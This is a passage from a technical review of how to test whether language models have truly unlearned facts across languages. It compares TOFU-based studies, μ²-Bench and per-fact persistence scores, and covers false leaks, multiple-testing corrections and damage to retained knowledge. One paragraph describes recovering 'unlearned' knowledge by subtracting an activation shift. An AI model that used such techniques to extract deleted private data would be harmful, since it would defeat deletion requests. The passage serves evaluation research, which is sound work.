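| Average | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

The models lost less than half of the gain when only the question was translated, and most of the rest when the answer was translated too. This is clearest in Llama, which gained nearly as much as the other models when only the question was translated but almost nothing when both were. It had apparently connected many of the translated questions with the facts but could not produce the translated answers.

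Even the largest gains were moderate when both changed, at 0.30 for Danish in Tiny Aya, 0.27 for Spanish in Qwen3 and 0.22 for English in Llama. When only the question changed, English gained the most in all three models, at 0.64 to 0.66. Spanish was the best language to teach in when both changed, but the average gain across the other languages was only 0.17 for Tiny Aya and 0.07 for Llama.

Some of these gains may reflect style rather than knowledge, because a model trained on thousands of TOFU answers gives higher probability to new answers that follow the same patterns. In Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues' experiment, a model that had learned only the retained facts gave most forget-set answers a probability of around 0.10. Style is therefore unlikely to explain much of the 0.47, but it could explain a large part of the 0.09. Subtracting the retain-only model's score instead of the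 original model's would remove most of this effect.

Xiang and colleagues tested the same distinction with written answers. They added an instruction to each question, such as "You must only answer this question in English", in the language in which the model had learned the facts. The table shows how many points this added to Qwen2.5's scores before unlearning.

| Taught in | English questions | Chinese questions | German questions | Russian questions | Turkish questions |
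|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 29 | 61 | 30 | 27 |
| Chinese | 11 | – | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| German | 33 | 22 | – | 5 | 18 |
| Russian | 20 | 8 | 15 | – | 7 |
| Turkish | 33 | 11 | 22 | 17 | – |

The English-taught model gained 61 points on German questions, far too many to come from guessing, so most of its failures in German must have come from trouble producing the answers. The Chinese-taught model gained only 10 to 12 points. It may have failed to connect the questions with the facts, perhaps because the names looked different. Gains this small could also come partly from better guesses in the stronger language, so a tester should give the same instruction to the retain-only reference.

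This explains why unlearning with English questions lowered the Turkish-taught model's Turkish score by 55 points, even though the model scored only 11 on those English questions. If the model had not connected the English questions with the facts, unlearning in English would probably have had much less effect. Across all 20 language pairs, the gain from the instruction had a correlation of 0.50 with how much unlearning spread. The link is loose, though. For example, the German-taught model gained 22 points on Chinese questions, but unlearning in Chinese lowered its German score by only 3.

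The internal activations support the same conclusion. In Qwen2.5, an English question and its translation produced similar activations through most of the model's layers and diverged near the end, where the model prepares its output. Unlearning changed the activations mainly in the late layers. Xiang and colleagues note that similar activations don't prove that the model is retrieving the same fact.

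They also tried to reverse the unlearning directly. They made a copy of the fine-tuned model unlearn a different group of authors and measured the average change in its activations on English questions. They then subtracted this change from the original unlearned model's activations while it answered. This recovered more than half of Qwen2.5's lost score in English and nearly all of Gemma 2's, and it worked to some extent in the other languages. Random changes of the same size recovered much less. Much of the knowledge had therefore survived, even though the models' answers suggested otherwise. The recovery figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the strength and position of the change that worked best on the forget set, and this also favours settings that did well by chance.

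When a model is weak in a language, a tester should run at least two kinds of test before and after unlearning: one with the question and answer both in that language, and one with the answer in the language in which the model was taught the fact. If the model fails only when it must answer in the weak language, anyone who can read the other language can still get the fact from it.

### Why *μ²-Bench* finds much more spread

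Xiang and colleagues found that knowledge spread little to other languages in Qwen2.5, but in *μ²-Bench* the fine-tuned Gemma 3 answered 79% of the questions correctly in languages it had not trained on. The difference is smaller for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which both studies tested. In *μ²-Bench*, it scored only 41% and 24% in the two groups of held-out languages, or 34% and 16% after correcting for a chance level of about 10%. The comparable figures for the English-taught model of Xiang and colleagues were roughly 10% for German and close to zero for the other three languages.

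The models in *μ²-Bench* also learned the facts in four languages instead of one, so a held-out language is more likely to resemble one of them. This is probably only a small part of the explanation. When Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 the facts in three languages, it scored between 10 and 26 on retained authors in the other two, compared with 6 to 17 after teaching in one.

The answers probably matter more. *μ²-Bench* uses the same questions for every person, so the model only has to produce an everyday word such as "bear" in a familiar sentence. TOFU's answers can include book titles, literary themes or several facts at once, which are much harder to express in a language the model is weak in.

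The scoring adds to this difference, because the judge in *μ²-Bench* checks only for the value, in any language, while the inference model used by Xiang and colleagues compares whole statements. A short correct answer can therefore count as a success in *μ²-Bench* and score close to zero in Xiang and colleagues' study.

Names could also contribute, because *μ²-Bench* keeps them in Latin letters in every language, while the translator used by Xiang and colleagues may have respelled them in Chinese and Russian. Respelling wouldn't explain the low scores in German and Turkish, which use Latin letters. To find out which differences matter, a researcher could train Qwen2.5 on both datasets in English only and score all the answers with both methods.

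The two studies therefore measure different things, so their results aren't competing estimates of how far knowledge spreads. *μ²-Bench* is closer to testing whether someone could extract a simple private detail, while Xiang and colleagues come closer to testing whether the model can give a full answer in the other language.

### Facts from pretraining

All these experiments teach the model new facts after pretraining. A real deletion request is more likely to concern facts learned during pretraining. A retain-only reference would then require repeating pretraining without the requester's data, the step that unlearning is meant to avoid. Xiang and colleagues also warn that such facts may respond differently to unlearning.

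The tester can still find out what was accessible before unlearning by asking the original model about the facts in each language. If it does no better than chance in a language, the tester treats that language as untested. The model should also be allowed to answer in its strongest language, since nobody knows which language it learned the facts in.

The harder part is finding a substitute for the reference. Several are possible, and all are imperfect:

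- Invented people with similar names and occupations show how well the model guesses. They are unlikely to match every clue in the questions about a real person.
- Facts that first appeared after the model's training data ends are real but unknown to it. The end date may be uncertain, though. Xiang and colleagues could find only unofficial estimates for Qwen2.5.
- An older model can't know about later events, but it may also be worse at the language, and would then guess less well than the model under test.
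- Shuffled answers work here too, provided that the tester has the same kinds of facts about other people.

Suppose the original model answers 45% of the Hindi questions about a group of real people correctly, the unlearned model answers 24% correctly, and both get 15% right on similar questions about invented people. The share of knowledge that survived is about (24 − 15) / (45 − 15), or 30%. The tester should also ask the unlearned model about comparable real people it is supposed to remember. If the score on those questions has fallen from 45% to 30%, much of the apparent forgetting is probably general damage to the model's Hindi.

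The choice of questions matters more for real people than for invented ones. A model can guess that an American novelist was born in the United States, but it is unlikely to guess the exact date of birth or the name of a primary school. When questions have rare answers, the chance level is close to zero, so an imperfect substitute for the reference causes less error. However, the original model may have answered fewer of these questions correctly, which would leave fewer facts to test.

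Training a model on real documents doesn't solve the problem. Skow and colleagues did this with the LORELEI news stories, which allows a comparison with a reference model trained without the forget set. But both models start from the same pretrained model, whose training data may already have covered the events. The reference would then contain some of the facts too, and an R of zero would mean only that unlearning had removed what the extra training added. To check for this earlier knowledge, a tester would have to compare the reference with one of the substitutes.

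## From per-language scores to one verdict

A test in many languages produces one score per language, but someone who has asked for a deletion needs a single answer. Averaging the scores into one can hide languages in which the facts survive.

### What an average hides

Skow and colleagues express removal as 100% minus residual access, so a figure above 100% means unlearning made the correct answer less accessible than in the retain-only reference. The table shows their average removal figures for models that learned and unlearned the facts in one language. In the last two columns, both the questions and the answers were in another language.

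| Method | Language of unlearning | Only the question in another language | Both in another language | Languages reaching 90% removal | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |

Gradient difference removed 110.5% on average when both question and answer were in another language, but 29% of languages fell short of 90%. Removal in the worst language was typically about 74%, so most of that 29% probably fell between 74% and 90%, and the other languages must have averaged around 120%. In the average, excess suppression in most languages cancelled out surviving knowledge in the rest.

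Capping removal at 100% would prevent this but bias the average, just as replacing negative scores with zero does when correcting for guessing. It is safer to report the average with the share of languages that reached 90% and the worst language's result.

The percentages also don't show how much access there was to remove. RMU left 9% of the access when only the question changed and 37% when both changed. But teaching had raised the probability of the correct answer by about 0.47 in the first case and 0.09 in the second, so the access left was roughly 0.04 and 0.03. In absolute terms, RMU may have left about as much access in the first case as in the second.

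Which language scores worst is partly luck, because the highest of many noisy results is usually too high. One check is whether the same language is worst in many models. Skow and colleagues counted how often each language was worst across 70 models per method. With RMU, it was Russian 27 times, English 10 times and Arabic 6 times. Most models had at least 36 qualifying languages, so chance alone would have made Russian the worst about twice at most.

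The other two methods had no such pattern. With SimNPO, Kannada was the worst language most often, but in only five cases. All five came from Llama, whose tokeniser splits some Indian scripts into many pieces, which may have raised the residuals. With gradient difference, North Levantine Arabic, Russian and Simplified Chinese were each the worst language four times. Russian and Simplified Chinese appear among the worst languages for all three methods, so a tester who looks for leaks only in languages with little training data would miss some of the worst cases.

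### Following each fact across languages

Per-language scores alone don't show whether the same facts survive in every language. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang and colleagues propose two scores that track each fact across languages.

To calculate the Knowledge Persistence Score, the tester starts with a base language and finds the forget-set facts that the model fails to give in that language. For each other language, the tester then calculates the share of those facts that the model still gives. The score is the average of these shares, and a lower score is better.

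The Knowledge Separability Score also uses the retain set. Each fact's forgetting score is the share of languages in which the model fails to give it, though another version uses answer probabilities. The separability score is the chance that a random forget-set fact has a higher forgetting score than a random retained fact, with ties counting as half. It is 1 if the forgetting scores separate the two sets perfectly and 0.5 if they don't separate them at all.

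The table applies both to four invented facts in three languages.

| Fact | Set | English | Hindi | Turkish | Forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | forget | wrong | right | right | 0.33 |
| B | forget | wrong | wrong | wrong | 1.00 |
| C | retain | right | right | right | 0.00 |
| D | retain | right | wrong | wrong | 0.67 |

With English as the base, the model has lost both A and B. It still gives one of the two in Hindi and one in Turkish, so persistence is 0.50. With Hindi or Turkish as the base, it has lost only B, which it has also lost everywhere else, so persistence is 0. Separability is 0.75 because the forget-set fact scores higher than the retained fact in three of the four pairs. The exception is the pair in which A scores lower than D.

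Now suppose A survived only in Hindi and B only in Turkish. The score in each language would stay the same, but someone who tried all three languages could recover both facts. Persistence with Hindi as the base would rise from 0 to 0.50.

Hwang and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B their invented facts in eight languages, then had it unlearn some of them in the same eight, holding out Afrikaans and Spanish. The table's results come from judged written answers on the smallest forget set, which has 38 facts about two people. Persistence is always measured from a training language and averaged over all eight.

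| Method | Separability, training | Separability, held-out | Persistence, training | Persistence, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.50 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Gradient difference | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for drift on retained facts | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| NPO | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
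| Pruning (deleting neurons tied to the forget set) | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The two scores seem to disagree about the held-out languages, where separability is worse but persistence is better. Weak knowledge before unlearning could explain both. If the model never knew a fact in Afrikaans, that fact can't persist there, and it looks forgotten if it was meant to be retained. Hwang and colleagues conclude that unlearning is harder in held-out languages, but neither score adjusts for what the model knew beforehand. The held-out persistence figures show that some facts survived, but not that removal worked better in those languages.

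In *μ²-Bench*, Hwang and colleagues compare the unlearned model's separability with that of the retain-only reference. Before unlearning, Gemma 3 was 50% below the reference in both the training and held-out languages. After NPO on the smallest forget set, it was 34% below in the training languages and 46% below in the held-out ones. This comparison may be too harsh on the unlearned model, because only the reference had learned the retained facts in the held-out languages.

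High separability can also hide damage when the forget set is small. Suppose a cutoff catches 35 of the 38 forget-set facts and only 5% (188) of the 3,762 retained facts. Only 16% of the facts above the cutoff then belong to the forget set. Hwang and colleagues therefore add a version of the score that penalises catching retained facts. Pruning and NPO had almost the same separability in the training languages, but on this version pruning scored 0.08 and NPO 0.48.

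Whether a lost fact persisted in other languages depended heavily on the language in which it was lost. With a forget set of 3% of the people, facts that the NPO model had lost in English survived in 17% of checks in other training languages, compared with 44% for facts lost in Hebrew or Tamil. Failure in English was therefore the better sign of general removal, though this may not hold for a model that has unlearned the facts only in English.

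Persistence can also understate what a determined user could find. With the smallest forget set and English as the base, NPO's persistence averaged 0.07 over seven other languages. A user who tried all seven could recover 7% of the facts lost in English if the same facts survived in every language, and up to 49% if different facts survived in each. Reporting the share of facts the model gives in at least one language would show which figure is closer, but that share tends to rise with the number of languages even when nothing has survived.

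### False leaks

Suppose a model has lost a fact, but in each language there is a 5% chance of a false leak, where the model guesses the fact or the judge wrongly accepts its answer. If these errors are independent across languages, the chance of at least one false leak in 12 languages is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. In 174 languages it is 99.99%, and the tester should expect about nine false leaks for every lost fact.

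The real rate can be higher than 5%. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B facts about real events from after its release, in ten languages. The retain-only model had never learned the facts in the forget set, but a judge still accepted 17% of its answers about them in English and an average of 13% in the other nine languages. About 17% of the facts would appear to have leaked in at least one language if the model guessed the same facts correctly in every language, rising to 76% if its guesses were independent across languages.

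Testers can ask each question again in different words and count only leaks that recur. If the two results are independent, this cuts the 5% rate to 0.25%, and the chance of at least one false leak to 3% over 12 languages and 35% over 174. But a model that guesses "summer" as someone's favourite season will probably guess it again when the question is reworded, so repetition is better at filtering out scoring accidents than at filtering out lucky guesses. Shao and colleagues asked about each fact in four wordings and found that average scores on the forget set changed by less than four percentage points, but these averages don't show whether the same facts leaked each time.

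To allow for guesses, the tester can ask the unlearned model about similar facts it was never taught, and count the languages in which each one scores as known. The threshold should be a count that few untaught facts reach. If an untaught fact has a 5% chance of scoring as known in each of 12 independent languages, 12% of such facts would score as known in at least two languages and 2% in at least three. With 174 languages, the threshold would have to be 15 to keep the share of untaught facts wrongly judged as leaks below 5%. The counts for untaught facts also reflect any guesses shared between languages.

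*μ²-Bench* already provides suitable material in its 50 people whom the model never learned about, each with 20 facts in all 12 languages. Each kind of fact needs its own threshold, since there are only four possible favourite seasons but 20 possible favourite animals. A fact that survives in only one or two languages will pass a threshold, so the tester should also retest any language where a leak appeared.

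Another option is to test whether each language leaks at all, using all the facts together. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate, here 5%, by the number of tests. The table shows how many of 40 forget-set questions a model would have to answer correctly before the tester could rule out chance, assuming a guess is right 5% of the time.

| Languages tested | Error rate allowed per language | Correct answers needed out of 40 |
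|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5 |
| 12 | 0.42% | 7 |
| 174 | 0.029% | 9 |

Correcting for 174 languages raises the number of correct answers required only from five to nine. Testing every fact separately in every language would mean 6,960 tests, and no single correct answer could count as evidence. If the aim is only to choose languages for another round of unlearning, the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is an option. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged languages.

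These corrections make it harder to establish a leak, so a model shouldn't pass just because no language reaches the corrected threshold. Otherwise a developer could make passing easier by adding languages. To claim removal everywhere, the tester should set a limit for residual access in advance and show that the model is below it in each language. These tests need no correction, because the model must pass all of them. But with many languages and few questions in each, even a model that has lost the facts will often fail in at least one language.

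### Separating removal from damage

A low score on the forget set can also mean that unlearning has damaged the model in that language. Scoring retained facts in the same language tests for such damage. Shao and colleagues pair each forget-set fact with a similar one to retain, such as facts about Hurricane Helene with facts about Hurricane Milton. The table shows average ROUGE-L scores after unlearning in one language at a time, when the goal was to remove the facts in all ten languages.

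| Model | Forget set, language of unlearning | Forget set, other languages | Retain set, language of unlearning | Retain set, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Retain-only | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gradient difference | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

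Gradient ascent gave the lowest forget-set scores, but its retain-set scores fell just as far. NPO looks selective in the language of unlearning. In the other languages, however, the forget-set score fell by 0.65 and the retain-set score by 0.37, so more than half of the apparent forgetting there was a decline shared by both sets.

A second experiment, which aimed to suppress facts in one language and leave them accessible in the others, produced a starker example. After NPO in Arabic, the model scored 0.596 on retained facts in Arabic but averaged 0.030 in the other languages. A tester who checked retained facts only in Arabic would have missed those low scores, and could have mistaken a low forget-set score in Bengali for removal.

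Shao and colleagues interpret such drops as damage, but the scoring method may explain part of them. They report ROUGE-L separately for nine pairs of topics, three each for unlearning in English, Chinese and Japanese. After NPO, retained facts scored 0.29 on average in other languages, and the scores varied so little that the three English pairs are unlikely to have averaged above 0.4. Yet after unlearning in English, a judge accepted 74% of the answers about retained facts in other languages, compared with 79% before. It accepted only 11% of the answers about the forget set, down from 85%. ROUGE-L probably gave low scores to many correct answers that were worded differently or written in another language.

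The Arabic result may have the same fault, since the researchers used the judge only after unlearning in English. If the retain-set score in a language is near zero, a low forget-set score in that language is not evidence that the knowledge was removed, whether the model or the scoring failed.

A general test of ability can't replace a test of the retained facts. In the same experiment, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on Belebele, the reading test, only from 81% to 79%, while the score on retained facts in other languages fell from 0.80 to 0.16. Belebele supplies a passage with each question, so it doesn't test memory.

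The tester should also count unreadable answers. Skow and colleagues trained models on the TOFU facts in six languages, then had them unlearn the forget set in English, in a well-chosen set of three, or in all six. Their judge evaluated the answers in all six languages.

| Unlearned in | Full disclosure | Gibberish | Fall in probability of retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
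| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Going from three languages to six lowered full disclosure by 6 percentage points but raised gibberish by 4, so broken answers may account for much of the improvement. The gibberish rate covers only answers about the forget set, so it doesn't measure the model's general writing. Performance on retained facts fell more with six languages than with the best three, but about as much as with English alone.

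Another experiment by Skow and colleagues shows why the rates of full disclosure and gibberish should be considered together. They changed how much weight each language had during unlearning. In one Llama model, this lowered full disclosure from 32% to 26% but raised gibberish from 6% to 18%. In a Qwen3 model, full disclosure fell from 34% to 26% and gibberish stayed below 1%, which is much better evidence that the knowledge was removed.

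Together, these checks give one of four results for each language:

| Before unlearning | Forget set afterwards | Retained facts afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model showed little knowledge | any score | any score | untested |
| Model knew the facts | reliably above the reference | any score | facts survive |
| Model knew the facts | close to the reference | nearly unchanged | removed |
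| Model knew the facts | close to or below the reference | much lower | inconclusive |

The model has failed if the facts survive in even one language. If they survive in none, the tester can claim removal only for the languages in the third row and should list the untested and inconclusive languages beside the verdict.

### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

Comparisons of unlearning methods must also control for when training stops. Longer training usually removes more knowledge in every language and does more damage, so a method that stops early will seem to preserve retained facts well because it has hardly removed anything.

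This is why Skow and colleagues stop each method at 95% removal in the language of unlearning. When they unlearn in several languages, removal must average 95% across them and reach at least 90% in each. Any large difference between methods in other languages should then reflect how far each method's effect spreads. The methods still differed slightly in the language of unlearning, where average removal ranged from 97.2% for SimNPO to 100.2% for RMU. That 3-point gap is small compared with the 47-point gap between RMU and gradient difference when both question and answer were in another language.

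The match applies only to the probability of the stored answers, so the tester still has to report written disclosures and damage separately.

In *μ²-Bench*, Hwang and colleagues instead match methods by how well they preserve retained facts, tuning each one to keep about 90% of the original probability of retained answers. This shows how much a method can remove for a given loss of retained knowledge, but it can leave too little forgetting to measure how far it spreads across languages. After gradient ascent on the largest forget set, one Gemma 3 model still answered every forget-set question correctly in its training languages. Its score in the held-out languages barely changed, from 79% to 78%, but the model had almost no forgetting to spread.

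The same problem affects the finding in *Knowledge Beyond Language* that larger forget sets are harder to unlearn. In the training languages, NPO's separability fell from 0.91 to 0.59 as the forget set grew from 1% to 5% of the people. But *Knowledge Beyond Language* chose each model by its probability on retained facts, and the learning rate for the largest set was a third of that for the smallest. Weaker unlearning may therefore explain the drop.
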